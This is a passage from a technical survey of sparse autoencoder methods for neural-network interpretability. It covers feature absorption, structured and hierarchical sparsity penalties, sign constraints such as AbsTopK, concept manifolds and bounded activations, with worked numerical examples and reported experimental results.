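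Feature splitting is a milder problem than absorption. One autoencoder had separate features for lowercase and uppercase L, which a researcher can easily combine because each has a clear meaning. After absorption, a researcher would have to find every word that a letter's feature leaves out.

The reverse replacement is also possible. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use the word "absorption" for a general feature that replaces specific ones. Suppose each fruit contributes a shared direction of length 1 and a perpendicular part of its own, of length α. If an input contains k different fruits, their k features cost λk under an L0 penalty and leave no error. A single "fruit" feature costs λ and leaves an error of α²k. It is cheaper when

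λ > α²k/(k − 1)

With α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 for two fruits and 0.33 for four. For one fruit there is no threshold, because the "fruit" feature incurs the same penalty as the specific feature and reconstructs less. Inputs with many members of a family therefore favour the general feature, and those with only one favour a specific feature.

Zhang and colleagues report that the formula was accurate to within 15% in all 30 simulated settings, but this check compared the losses of the two options without training any autoencoders. Trained TopK autoencoders switched within one step of the predicted budget in 12 of 16 settings. In two layers of Pythia-160M, the predicted order correlated at −0.61 and −0.91 with a measure of how strongly the dictionary favours a word family's general direction. These correlations were computed on held-out word families, but the researchers had used other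 families to choose a different version of the measure for each layer, after their preregistered measure turned out to depend mainly on family size. The formula is a plausible account of the incentive, but the evidence that it governs real dictionaries is indirect.

### Group and exclusive penalties

The simplest structured penalties divide the features into groups in advance. Group sparsity, also known as the group lasso, adds up the lengths of the groups:

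group norm = Σ √(sum of squared values in the group)

Exclusive sparsity squares the L1 norm of each group before adding:

exclusive penalty = Σ (sum of absolute values in the group)²

Suppose features 1 and 2 form one group, and features 3 and 4 another:

| Feature values | L1 | Group norm | Exclusive penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4, 0, 0) | 7 | 5 + 0 = 5 | 7² + 0² = 49 |
| (3, 0, 4, 0) | 7 | 3 + 4 = 7 | 3² + 4² = 25 |

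The L1 penalty is the same for both patterns. The group norm is lower for the first, in which one whole group is active and the other is inactive, so it suits concepts that occur together, such as "beak" and "feathers". The exclusive penalty is lower for the second, in which each group has one active feature, so it suits alternatives, such as the possible colours of one spot.

This happens because the penalties differ in how much they increase when a feature first moves away from zero. Suppose feature 1 has the value 3, feature 2 is in the same group, and feature 3 is in a group whose features are all zero. Raising feature 2 slightly adds almost nothing to the group norm, while raising feature 3 adds the full amount of the change. Group sparsity can therefore set whole groups to zero, but it leaves most features in an active group non-zero. Under the exclusive penalty, raising feature 2 slightly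 adds about 6 times the change, while raising feature 3 slightly adds almost nothing. This penalty produces zeros within groups but rarely sets a whole group to zero.

Both penalties also shrink values. If two concepts in one group have perpendicular directions and target values of 3 and 4, a group penalty with λ = 2 reduces the values to 2.4 and 3.2, which keeps their ratio, while L1 with the same λ would give 2 and 3. The exclusive penalty shrinks values much more. It sets the 3 to zero only when λ reaches 3, which also reduces the 4 to 1.

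With a fixed dictionary, both problems are convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. A standard method alternates between reducing the error and shrinking the values, and after t steps its loss exceeds the best possible loss by at most a constant divided by t. That guarantee doesn't extend to training an autoencoder, which learns the dictionary at the same time and must compute the values in one pass.

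Containment needs groups that overlap. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) mentions earlier work on tree-structured sparse coding, which penalises patterns of active features that don't fit a hierarchy. For dogs and animals, one such penalty is

|dog| + √(animal² + dog²)

where the words stand for the feature values. On a dog, the separate features cost 1 + 1.41 = 2.41. The merged dictionary costs 1.41 + 1.41 = 2.83, so complete absorption no longer pays. Partial absorption still does. If the dog direction contains a third of the animal direction, the cost falls to about 2.30, and the "animal" feature has a value of about 0.67 on dogs.

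Training can also get around this penalty, because the groups apply to numbered places in the dictionary and training decides which concept goes where. If the merged "dog" direction takes a place outside the "animal" group, with no feature above it, its penalty is only 1.41.

### Penalties on image regions

In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) group the patches of an image rather than the features. The method clusters patches that are close together and linked by the network's attention into regions, which might be a hat or a chair. For each feature and region, it then computes the Euclidean norm of the feature's values across the region's patches.

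The group penalty adds these lengths over all features and averages over regions. The exclusive penalty adds each feature's lengths across regions, squares the sum and averages over features. To avoid shrinkage, Liao and colleagues replace every non-zero value with 1 when they compute the penalties, and use a straight-through estimator to pass gradients through this step. Suppose a region has four patches. One feature active on all four contributes √4 = 2 to the group penalty, while four features that are each active on one patch contribute 4 in total. For the exclusive penalty, a feature active on four patches of one region contributes 2² = 4, and a feature active on one patch in each of four regions contributes 4² = 16. The group penalty therefore favours using the same features across a region's patches, and the exclusive penalty favours confining each feature to one region.

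Liao and colleagues added both penalties to TopK autoencoders on four layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that processes images and text. They measured the overlap between the patches where a feature is active and the best-matching region, on a scale from 0 to 1. In layer 15, the average overlap rose from 0.516 to 0.594. The number of active features fell from 256 to between 180 and 215, with over 99% of the variance still explained.

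This overlap score uses the same clustering method as the training penalty, so some improvement was to be expected. A test of each penalty separately is more informative:

| Penalties | Overlap with a region | Agreement between patches in a region |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.524 | 0.199 |
| Exclusive only | 0.568 | 0.080 |
| Group only | 0.522 | 0.211 |
| Both | 0.555 | 0.153 |

The second score measures how much the patches in a region activate the same features. The exclusive penalty caused all of the gain in overlap but more than halved this second score. The group penalty recovered part of that loss, but the score was still lower with both penalties than with neither.

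Results on text and images together are also mixed. Language models summarized what each feature responded to in images and in text, then judged whether the two summaries matched. Among features that responded to both, the share with matching summaries rose in every layer, for example from 32% to 35% in layer 15. But the share of interpretable features that responded to both fell from 68% to 40% in that layer. Multiplying the two shares gives the proportion of all interpretable features with matching summaries, which fell from about 22% to 14%. This proportion also fell in layers 10 and 20 and rose slightly in layer 5. Features that responded only to images became less consistent in layers 10, 15 and 20.

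The exclusive penalty is based on the assumption that a concept belongs in one region, which is often wrong. A feature for "red" should be active on both a red car and a red sign across the street. In one image, the new autoencoder had separate features for different people, while the ordinary one had a single feature for "person". Liao and colleagues count this as an improvement. It does help to tell people apart, but this kind of splitting hides the general concept needed to detect people.

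### Nested dictionaries

Another approach protects general concepts without specifying any groups. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, require the first features in the dictionary to reconstruct the activation by themselves. With nested dictionaries of, say, 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 features, the loss is

‖x − x̂₁₀₀₀‖² + ‖x − x̂₄₀₀₀‖² + ‖x − x̂₁₆₀₀₀‖²

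where x̂₁₀₀₀ uses only the first 1,000 features, and so on. An auxiliary loss for dead features comes on top. The name refers to Russian nesting dolls.

The dog example shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the small dictionary contains only the "animal" feature and the large one contains both features. If "animal" is active on a dog, the small dictionary misses only d, for a squared error of 1. If "animal" is inactive, the small dictionary misses both a and d, for an error of 2. Absorption adds 1 to the error and reduces L1 by only 0.59, so it lowers the total loss only if λ is above 1.7, far more than the 0.2 in the earlier examples. However, the small dictionary has too few features to represent all the concepts, which makes feature hedging more likely.

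Bussmann and colleagues first tested this on artificial data in which concepts formed a tree. In an ordinary autoencoder, general features were inactive when more specific ones were active, while the nested version recovered the true directions with only slight mixing. They also used a small model trained on children's stories to track a feature for female words, such as "she", "girl" and "Sue", across ordinary autoencoders of increasing size. The feature was active on "Lily" in the autoencoder with 300 features but not in the one with 1,000, because a separate "Lily" feature had absorbed that case.

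On Gemma 2 2B, the nested autoencoders had much less absorption than the alternatives at an average of 40 active features, and their directions were less similar to each other. They were also better at detecting labelled concepts and at removing a chosen concept, and their performance usually did not get worse as the dictionary grew. Their reconstruction error was slightly higher, so worse reconstruction went with better concepts, as in the experiments with a wrong L0.

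Nesting doesn't ensure that different training runs find the same features, as *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out. Zhang and colleagues argue that it also makes specific features easier to lose. If the general direction is always present, each specific feature has to reduce the error by more than λ. This lowers the value of λ at which specific features are lost to α², regardless of how many fruits there are.

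### Do the hierarchies mean anything?

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) compared six types of autoencoder on three image encoders. For most types, they built the hierarchy after training by making feature A the parent of feature B if A was nearly always active when B was. They then checked whether children were more specific than their parents, whether siblings were similar and whether the values of parents and children rose together. They measured a feature's specificity by how similar the images that activate it are to each other.

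An ordinary TopK autoencoder did well on the first two checks. About a third of its features fitted into the hierarchy, and the children were mostly more specific than their parents. It found the concepts without any imposed structure, but their values were inconsistent. Parents were often weaker than their children, and a parent's value didn't reliably rise when a child's did. Grandien and colleagues call this soft absorption. It resembles the partial absorption in the artificial data.

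Nested dictionaries reduced complete absorption but not soft absorption. They also learned mostly general features, and child features were more specific than their parents only about as often as expected by chance. A variant that nests the number of active features instead of the dictionary did better. It has to reconstruct each input with a few features and again with more. It was the only method to produce hierarchies with clearly more than two levels, although the lower levels differed little in specificity. EWG-SAE, which uses fixed groups of features, was no better than TopK and often slightly worse.

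Other designs build the hierarchy into the encoder. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) introduces H-SAE, which uses a small autoencoder for general concepts and attaches another autoencoder to each of its features to represent refinements of that concept. Only a few of the attached autoencoders run on any given input. The design follows a finding by Park and colleagues that, for a concept with several possible values, language models use one direction to represent whether the concept applies and a small subspace to represent which value it takes.

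In Grandien and colleagues' test, H-SAE had 361 general features (parents) with 16 refinements (children) each. Parents were consistently active with their children, as the design requires, but the children were almost never more specific than their parents, and many had no clear meaning. This is the strongest evidence that an imposed hierarchy can fail to order concepts from general to specific, though the comparison was somewhat unfair to H-SAE. The researchers counted all of its features, but for the other methods they kept only features that fitted into a hierarchy and removed noisy ones. The test also used images, while H-SAE's design was based on language models.

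The number 16 is a guess. In the hierarchies built after training, parents had an average of 4.5 to 17 children, depending on the autoencoder. *Tree SAE* (2026) lets the tree change during training, and features can move to a new parent to prevent them from dying. Each feature's parent controls when the feature can be active, and each level has its own reconstruction loss.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) changes the encoder to choose features by matching pursuit, which picks the feature that best explains the activation, subtracts its contribution and repeats the process on the remainder. On the activation (0.6, 0.8) from earlier, it would pick d₃, leaving no remainder, so it avoids TopK's double counting. But matching pursuit also makes similar features less likely to be active together. On the image encoder CLIP, Grandien and colleagues found so few features regularly active together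 that they couldn't build a hierarchy.

### A sparse part and a low-rank part

All the methods so far require some decision about groups, levels or regions. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, let training find the relations. They argue that concepts in text depend on one another in ways that sparsity alone ignores, and write the feature values as a sum, f = S + R. S is sparse, and R captures features that vary together. The loss is

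‖x − x̂‖² + λ(Σ|Sᵢ|ᵖ + γ‖R‖ₙᵤ꜀)

The penalty on S uses p-annealing, and γ sets the relative weight of the penalty on R. That penalty is the nuclear norm ‖R‖ₙᵤ꜀, the sum of R's singular values. Each singular value measures how much the matrix varies along one of its independent patterns. Penalising their sum favours a matrix of low rank, whose rows are all combinations of a few patterns.

Suppose R has a row for each input and a column for each feature. Here are two possibilities for two inputs and two features:

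| Values on input 1 | Values on input 2 | Sum of absolute values | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 4 | 2 |
| (2, 0) | (0, 2) | 4 | 4 |

An L1 penalty doesn't depend on whether features are active together, while the nuclear norm favours features that always are. The nuclear norm therefore has roughly the same effect as group sparsity, but doesn't require the groups to be known in advance. However, it doesn't distinguish a specific concept and a general one, such as "dog" and "animal", from parts that occur together, such as "beak" and "feathers", because it doesn't represent which concept is more general.

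Liu and colleagues compared this autoencoder with TopK, BatchTopK and p-annealing on the last layer of three Pythia models, using pairs of texts that differ in one concept. The structured autoencoder had the highest average correlation with the concepts and the lowest reconstruction error. All correlations were below 0.8, where 1 is perfect.

The comparison with p-annealing is the most useful because the main difference is the low-rank part, but it doesn't show that this part represents real relations between concepts. R has no penalty on the number of non-zero values, so the autoencoder may have more freedom to reconstruct. A comparison at equal L0 would help to settle this, but the main results give only correlation and error.

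### Blocks and sequences

Some concepts need several numbers to describe them. The direction an object faces, for example, varies around a circle, so describing it smoothly takes at least two coordinates. An ordinary sparse autoencoder tends to split such a circle into many separate features, one for each range of angles. A block of two features that switch on together can represent the whole circle, with the values inside the block free to vary. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) applies block sparsity to visual concepts of this kind. Here a group of features represents a single concept, so the features should be interpreted together.

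*Structuring Sparsity* also cites work on temporal sparse autoencoders, which use the order of words in a text. The topic of a passage usually lasts for many tokens, while a concept such as "plural noun" may last for only one. Grouping neighbouring tokens therefore carries the same risk as grouping the patches of a region, because a constraint that makes features persist would suit the topic but blur the "plural noun" feature across neighbouring tokens. Graphs have so far been more useful for describing dictionaries than for training them. For example, Grandien and colleagues' hierarchies are graphs of which features are active together, and they leave the autoencoder unchanged.

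### When a grouping is false

Exclusive groups are meant to remove the incentive that L1 creates to merge concepts into one feature, but a wrong group can strengthen it. Suppose someone puts "red" and "square" in one exclusive group. For a red square, the penalty is then (1 + 1)² = 4 with separate features, but only 1.41² = 2 with a single merged "red square" feature, so merging lowers the penalty. If the two concepts are in different groups, the penalty for separate features is 1² + 1² = 2, the same as for the merged feature, and the incentive to merge disappears.

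Group sparsity also penalizes a weak activation too little when another feature in the group is strongly active. If "cat" and "invoice" share a group and "cat" has the value 3, giving "invoice" a value of 0.3 adds only 0.015 to the group norm, whereas it adds 0.3 to the L1 norm. The "invoice" feature can then stay weakly active on cats, which matters most if every non-zero value counts as "present".

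It isn't always clear whether a grouping is false. One of the hierarchies that Grandien and colleagues found put swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards under "pool". Another put angels with birds, probably because of their wings. Billiards and swimming pools look little alike, but CLIP learned from images with captions, so the group may correctly describe how the network represents them. The group would then help predict the network's mistakes, although it would be misleading as a classification of images.

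Exclusive groups are safest where the concepts in a group exclude one another by definition. In the chess experiments, for example, the possible pieces on one square would form a natural group because a square can't hold two pieces, provided that labels or other information tie each feature to its concept. Without such information, nested dictionaries or nested limits on the number of active features are a better choice, because they assume only that some concepts are more general than others. They are most useful when a feature like "animal" needs to be active on every animal. Someone who only wants to browse the concepts in a network can train an ordinary TopK autoencoder and build the hierarchy afterwards, since a wrong link can be deleted without retraining.

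## Requiring features to be non-negative

A sign constraint requires each feature's value to be zero or more. It applies to each feature separately, unlike a grouping, which restricts which features may be active together. Most sparse autoencoders impose this constraint by using ReLU, which replaces every negative score with zero. The constraint suits values that measure strength, but it splits an axis with two ends, such as cold and hot, into two features.

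### Sums without subtraction

If feature values can't be negative, the decoder can add directions to b but not subtract them, so the possible reconstructions form a cone with its tip at b. For example, with d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and b = 0, the reconstructions fill only the quarter of the plane where both coordinates are zero or more, whereas signed values would let them fill the whole plane.

Covering a plane with non-negative combinations of features takes at least three directions, for example 120° apart, and covering n dimensions takes at least n + 1. A dictionary with thousands of features can easily do this, so the constraint rarely limits what the whole dictionary can represent. It has more effect on the few features active on one input. Signed combinations of k independent directions fill 2ᵏ cones, one for each pattern of signs, and the constraint leaves only the cone where no value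 is negative.

Non-negative features can still cancel in some cases. If a dictionary contains both d and −d, values of 3 and 2 give 3d − 2d = d, the same result as a value of 1 on d alone. An L1 penalty discourages this because the values sum to 5 instead of 1. Individual numbers in the activation can also cancel, because directions may have negative entries. For example, the second entries cancel in (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0).

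Ruling out all cancellation requires the decoder weights to be non-negative too. This is a much stronger constraint, and it makes sense only for data without negative numbers. Neuron activations after a ReLU meet that condition, but the activations passed from layer to layer in a language model do not. Autoencoders for language models therefore usually require only the feature values to be non-negative.

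### When non-negative patterns are parts

Non-negative matrix factorisation approximates each data point, such as the pixel values of an image, as a weighted sum of learned patterns, with no negative numbers in the patterns or the weights. Lee and Seung (1999), in *Learning the parts of objects by non-negative matrix factorization*, applied it to photographs of faces and obtained patterns resembling eyes, noses and mouths. Principal component analysis, which allows subtraction, gave patterns covering the whole face. Without subtraction, one pattern cannot cancel an unwanted nose in another, so patterns that suit many faces tend to be small.

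This tendency does not always hold. Suppose two images have two pixels each, with the values (2, 1) and (1, 2). The patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1) reconstruct both images exactly, but so do the patterns (2, 1) and (1, 2), where each "part" is a complete image. If the data also include the images (1, 0) and (0, 1), only the first pair works (up to scaling), because no other two non-negative patterns can produce both of these images using non-negative weights.

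*When does non-negative matrix factorization give a correct decomposition into parts?* (Donoho and Stodden, 2003) proves that the true parts are the only solution to the factorization if each part has a pixel that no other part uses and the images show the parts in every combination. Real photographs rarely meet these conditions exactly.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives a related test for dictionaries with non-negative values, an L1 penalty and directions of any sign. Every optimal dictionary passes the test, but a dictionary that passes is not necessarily optimal. Features pass if each is sometimes active alone and each is inactive on at least half of the inputs. "Dog" and "animal" fail because "dog" is never active without "animal", so an optimal dictionary cannot contain both in their ordinary form. Absorption resolves this by making "animal" inactive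 on dogs.

### Hoyer's measure of sparseness

Non-negative factorisation often produces sparse patterns, but it does not let the researcher choose how sparse they are. Hoyer (2004), in *Non-negative Matrix Factorization with Sparseness Constraints*, added that choice, using the measure

sparseness = (√n − L1/L2) / (√n − 1)

where n is the number of values and L1/L2 is the ratio that Jacquier and colleagues used as a penalty. For (3, 4, 0, 0), √n is 2, L1 is 7 and L2 is 5, so the sparseness is (2 − 1.4)/(2 − 1) = 0.6.

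| Values | L1 | L2 | Sparseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| (3, 4, 0, 0) | 7 | 5 | 0.6 |
| (3, −4, 0, 0) | 7 | 5 | 0.6 |
| (5, 0, 0, 0) | 5 | 5 | 1 |

The measure runs from 0, when all values have the same magnitude, to 1, when only one is non-zero. Changing a value's sign does not affect it, so it can be used to compare signed and non-negative autoencoders.

Hoyer's sparseness measure is less convenient for large dictionaries. Adding 96 zeros to (3, 4, 0, 0) raises the score from 0.6 to 0.96. In a dictionary of 16,384 features, 64 equally active features give 0.94 and 256 give 0.88, so a fourfold difference in L0 changes the score by only 0.06.

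### Why an axis becomes two features

*AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) makes the main objection to non-negative values, arguing that many concepts are axes with two meaningful ends, such as male and female or positive and negative sentiment. A signed feature can represent both ends with one direction, while a non-negative autoencoder either needs two features with opposite directions or fails to represent one end.

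Splitting a signed feature into two non-negative ones need not make the representation less sparse. Suppose a gender axis has the value 1 on 5% of tokens, −1 on another 5% and 0 on the rest. One signed feature would be active on 10% of tokens, while two non-negative features would be active on 5% each. Either way, the average L0 and L1 are 0.1 and the reconstructions are identical. The split requires only one more dictionary entry, but the researcher has to find both features and recognise that they belong together.

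A concept without an opposite can also split into two features if it is common enough. Suppose its strength is 0 on 40% of tokens, 1 on 20% and 2 on 40%. With the offset at 0, one feature reconstructs these strengths with an average value of 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.0. With the offset at 1, two opposite features are needed. One is 1 where the strength is 0 and the other is 1 where the strength is 2, so their values total 0.8 on average. An L1 penalty is therefore lower for the pair, even though "less than 1" is not a concept of its own.

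The offset moves to the median because the median minimises the average absolute distance. Dorrell proves that values along a single line never need more than two features, even if they form several clumps. When the penalty is small, one feature is enough if the concept takes its lowest value on more than half of the inputs. Otherwise the optimal dictionary contains two features that point in opposite directions.

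Such pairs appear in real dictionaries. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) scores how close each feature that is active on a large share of tokens comes to having an exact opposite, comparing both encoder and decoder directions. Most features active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9, where 1 means an exact opposite. According to Dorrell, the pairs disappeared when the autoencoder allowed negative values, and none of these common features was active on more than half of the tokens, as his calculation predicts.

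### Three encoders as single steps

To show where the sign constraint enters, Zhu and colleagues derive the usual encoders from one algorithm. They keep the dictionary fixed and look for the feature values z that minimise

½‖x − Dz − b‖² + λR(z)

where R is a sparsity penalty. The proximal gradient method solves problems of this form by repeating two moves:

1. Change z in the direction that reduces the reconstruction error fastest, which gives a vector u.
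2. Replace u with the vector v that minimises ½‖v − u‖² + λR(v), a compromise between staying close to u and reducing the penalty.

If z starts at zero and the step size is 1, the first move gives u = Dᵀ(x − b), which contains the dot product of x − b with every direction. These are scores like those an encoder computes. Replacing Dᵀ with a learned matrix and −Dᵀb with a learned offset turns the first move into the encoder's linear part. The second move becomes the activation function, and its form depends on R:

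| Penalty, with negative values forbidden | What the second move does to the scores | Activation function |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Subtracts λ and replaces negative results with zero | ReLU with an offset |
| L0 | Keeps scores of at least √(2λ) | JumpReLU |
| No cost up to k active features, an infinite cost beyond | Keeps the k largest | TopK |

The first row is soft thresholding. In the second row, keeping a score u adds λ to the objective, while dropping it adds ½u², and the two are equal at u = √(2λ). The earlier formulas had λ/2 and √λ instead of λ and √(2λ) because they did not halve the squared error.

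In each row, R includes a separate term that rules out negative values by becoming infinite if any value is below zero. Removing this term leaves the sparsity penalty unchanged, so sparsity doesn't require non-negative values.

The derivation is less informative about how good these encoders are. Because z starts at zero, each feature's score is computed without accounting for the other features, so TopK with k = 2 counted the overlap between d₂ and d₃ twice on the activation (0.6, 0.8). A step size of 1 is also too large for the method's usual guarantee. With an L1 penalty and a dictionary that has 16 times as many unit-length directions as dimensions, the guarantee requires a step size below 1/8. Zhu and colleagues treat the single step as an approximation and rely on the learned weights to improve it.

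### AbsTopK and its results

Removing the ban on negative values from the third row of the table gives AbsTopK, which keeps the k scores with the largest absolute values, along with their signs. If k = 2 and the scores are 2.0, −3.0, 0.5 and 1.0, TopK keeps 2.0 and 1.0, while AbsTopK keeps 2.0 and −3.0.

Zhu and colleagues compared AbsTopK with TopK and JumpReLU on two layers each of GPT-2 Small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B. They set k to between 51 and 256, about a tenth of the activation's dimensions. In one example, an AbsTopK feature was positive on "man" and negative on "woman" in otherwise identical sentences. AbsTopK also had the lowest reconstruction error at most sparsity levels.

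Across eight layers and six tests of the features, AbsTopK had the best score in 40 of 48 comparisons, tied in one and lost seven. It lost, for example, at detecting labelled concepts from a few features in one layer of Pythia and one of Qwen. Its gains were most consistent on two tests that remove features and measure the effect on classifiers, both of which it won in every layer. One checks whether the removal breaks a misleading link, such as one between gender and profession, and the other checks whether it affects only the intended concept. However, *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* notes that a 2026 audit questioned the reliability of these two tests.

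Zhu and colleagues also used single features to make models safer. In layer 18 of Qwen3-4B, AbsTopK raised the score on HarmBench, a test of resistance to harmful requests, from 17.0 to 81.3, compared with 78.2 for TopK. It lowered the score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 77.3 to 75.9, a slightly smaller drop than with TopK. A simpler method, which takes the difference between the average activations of two labelled sets of examples, scored 80.6 on HarmBench and 75.8 on MMLU. In the other three layers, the simpler method scored slightly higher than AbsTopK on HarmBench and no higher on MMLU.

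These comparisons give AbsTopK an advantage in capacity. A signed feature can move the reconstruction either way along its direction, so m signed features offer as many directions as 2m non-negative ones. Better reconstruction with the same number of features is therefore not evidence that the network represents opposite concepts in opposite directions.

A fairer comparison gives the signed autoencoder half as many features as the non-negative one. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* makes this comparison with a gated autoencoder that has a threshold on each side of zero. In tests at three places in each of two language models, at an L0 of 64, a signed autoencoder with 16,384 features explained about as much variance as a non-negative one with 32,768. The differences ranged from −0.008 to +0.022.

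Even this comparison is not quite equal, because on one set of activations from Pythia-1B, nearly three quarters of the non-negative features were dead. That left about 8,600 live ones, roughly half as many as in the signed dictionary, so some of the signed version's success may come from keeping more features alive. On the same activations, AbsTopK with 32,768 features explained 0.666 of the variance, compared with 0.711 for the non-negative gated autoencoder. The two differed in more than sign, but the result shows that allowing negative values matters less than other parts of the design.

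### What the negative side of a feature means

Many concepts have no meaningful negative. For example, a text can't contain a negative amount of Arabic script. If a feature for Arabic script could go below zero, its negative values could represent something else, and the positive and negative values would each need their own explanation.

Training can lead networks to place unrelated concepts in opposite directions. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, four concepts fitted into two dimensions as two opposite pairs, although nothing in the data made them opposites. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* finds similar pairs in another toy network. One autoencoder feature pointed in the same direction as one concept and almost exactly opposite to another. It was active on every input with the first concept and on none with the second. A score that ignored sign would count both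 concepts as recovered, though the autoencoder had recovered only the first.

Tests on language models support this objection. In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, the share of features with enough positive and negative values to measure both sides ranged from about 4% to 77%, depending on the model, layer component and dictionary size. But in a blinded audit, judges could rarely name an opposition between a feature's two sides. One feature had "Parent Revolution", the name of an organisation, on one side and words linked to media owned by Rupert Murdoch on the other. Signed features therefore often save space by combining two largely unrelated concepts.

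The judges could rarely name an opposition between paired non-negative features either, even when their directions were almost opposite. Joining such a pair after training may therefore create a feature without a single meaning. One practical advantage of signed features is that raising or lowering a single feature pushed the model's behaviour in opposite directions, while a pair of non-negative features did not work as a two-way control.

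Allowing features to take both signs also doesn't ensure that each pair of opposite concepts gets a single feature. The same paper tested this on artificial data with 16 such pairs represented in two dimensions. When two or more pairs were active on an input, fewer than 5% of the pairs had a single feature with the right direction and signs.

### Continuous concepts and curved shapes

Some concepts vary continuously instead of having two ends. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studied these in Llama 3.1 8B, using activations from sentences that differed mainly in one quantity, such as the temperature or the year. The activations formed curved shapes, called manifolds, with similar meanings close together. Days of the week formed a circle and years a helix. Moving an activation along one of these shapes changed the model's answers smoothly,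 for example from "cold" towards "hot".

Two perpendicular directions with signed values can describe every point on a circle around the origin, since the point at angle θ is (cos θ, sin θ). If the values must be non-negative, the same two directions cover only a quarter of the circle, and covering all of it takes at least three directions. Moving the offset b could place the whole circle in the quarter of the plane they reach, but this works only if the concept is present on every input, because both features would have to be active even when it was absent.

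Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two ways a dictionary can represent a shape. It can capture the shape with a small fixed group of features, one for each dimension the shape occupies, or tile the shape with features that are each active on one part of it. In tests, TopK captured artificial shapes best when k was about equal to the number of shapes present. With a larger k, many redundant features became active, which Bhalla and colleagues call dilution.

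They then trained five types of non-negative autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. None captured the shapes compactly, since adding features kept improving the reconstruction of a shape even when there were already many more features than dimensions it occupied. Among the features for years, some responded to the last digit and so became active once every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. The features for days of the week specialised in particular days.

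The features for one shape did not reliably have similar directions, so comparing directions was a poor way to find them. Looking at which features tended to be active together, or tended not to be, worked better. With this method, Bhalla and colleagues recovered groups of features for temperature and colour, and an unexpected group for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements.

These results don't show that the sign constraint causes the fragmentation, because the comparison included no signed autoencoder. The theory behind the comparison also underestimates how many features non-negative autoencoders need. Its proof that a group of features can capture a shape uses an ideal encoder that can output negative values, which lets it represent a circle with two features instead of the three or more that non-negative features would require. But the groups found in practice have far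 more than three features, so most of the fragmentation probably has other causes, such as the number of active features allowed.

A feature that covers part of a shape has its highest value at one point on the shape and lower values on either side. For example, a feature that peaks around 1987 measures closeness to that year. A low value can mean an earlier year, a later year or no year at all, so a reader needs the values of the whole group of features to locate an input on the shape.

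### Which readings the constraint fits

Requiring features to be non-negative makes sense when a feature's value measures how strongly a concept is present. Zero then means that the concept contributes nothing, and a negative contribution has no meaning. Non-negative features are the better default in this case, because if a feature can also take negative values, those values are likely to represent a second concept that needs its own explanation.

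Requiring features to be non-negative is wrong in principle for positions on an axis with two ends, but it does limited damage because two opposite features hold the same information. Subtracting one value from the other gives the position. Signed values are worth using to move a model both ways along an axis, or when the dictionary must be small. Researchers who use them should check both inputs that give a feature positive values and inputs that give it negative values before naming it.

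Features that represent presence or absence, probabilities or shares can't be negative, but they also need an upper limit. Non-negativity alone would allow a value of 7, which is not a valid yes/no value or probability.

Log-probabilities don't fit the constraint because they are never positive. A ReLU would set them all to 0, which would mean that every concept is certainly present. Reversing their sign makes them non-negative, so a ReLU leaves them unchanged, but larger values then mean that a concept is less probable. Zero still means certainly present, so a sparsity penalty would still wrongly push values toward certain presence.

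## Bounding the range of feature values

Methods that cap feature values differ in whether they allow values between the lower and upper limits, and in whether the cap applies to each feature separately or to all features together.

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, describe the activation functions of many autoencoders in the same way. The encoder computes a score for each feature, and the activation function replaces the list of scores with the nearest list of permitted values. Here is what four such functions do to two lists of scores:

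| Permitted values | Activation function | (0.6, 0.8, 1.0) becomes | (3, 4, 5) becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or more | ReLU | (0.6, 0.8, 1.0) | (3, 4, 5) |
| 0 to 1 | Capped ReLU | (0.6, 0.8, 1.0) | (1, 1, 1) |
| 0 or 1 | Step at 0.5 | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| 0 or more, with a total of 1 | Sparsemax | (0.13, 0.33, 0.53) | (0, 0, 1) |

If no value can exceed 1 and every direction has length 1, d₁ and d₂ can reconstruct only the points in a square with sides of length 1, instead of a quarter of the plane. Letting the directions vary in length removes this restriction, and the length of a direction then sets the largest contribution its feature can make. But it also reopens the loophole of shrinking the values and lengthening the directions. Only strictly binary values prevent this, because a value of 1 can't be reduced to 0.5.

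### Sigmoid features with a target average

Andrew Ng's 2011 lecture notes on sparse autoencoders, for a course at Stanford, keep each value between 0 and 1 with a sigmoid. Since L0 is useless for sigmoid values, the notes instead constrain each feature's average value over the training data. The researcher chooses a small target ρ (rho), such as 0.05. If the actual average is ρ̂, the penalty for that feature is

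ρ ln(ρ/ρ̂) + (1 − ρ) ln((1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ̂))

This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Here it compares two biased coins, one that lands heads with probability ρ and one with probability ρ̂. For a target of 0.05 and an actual average of 0.2, the penalty is

0.05 ln(0.05/0.2) + 0.95 ln(0.95/0.8) = −0.069 + 0.163 = 0.094

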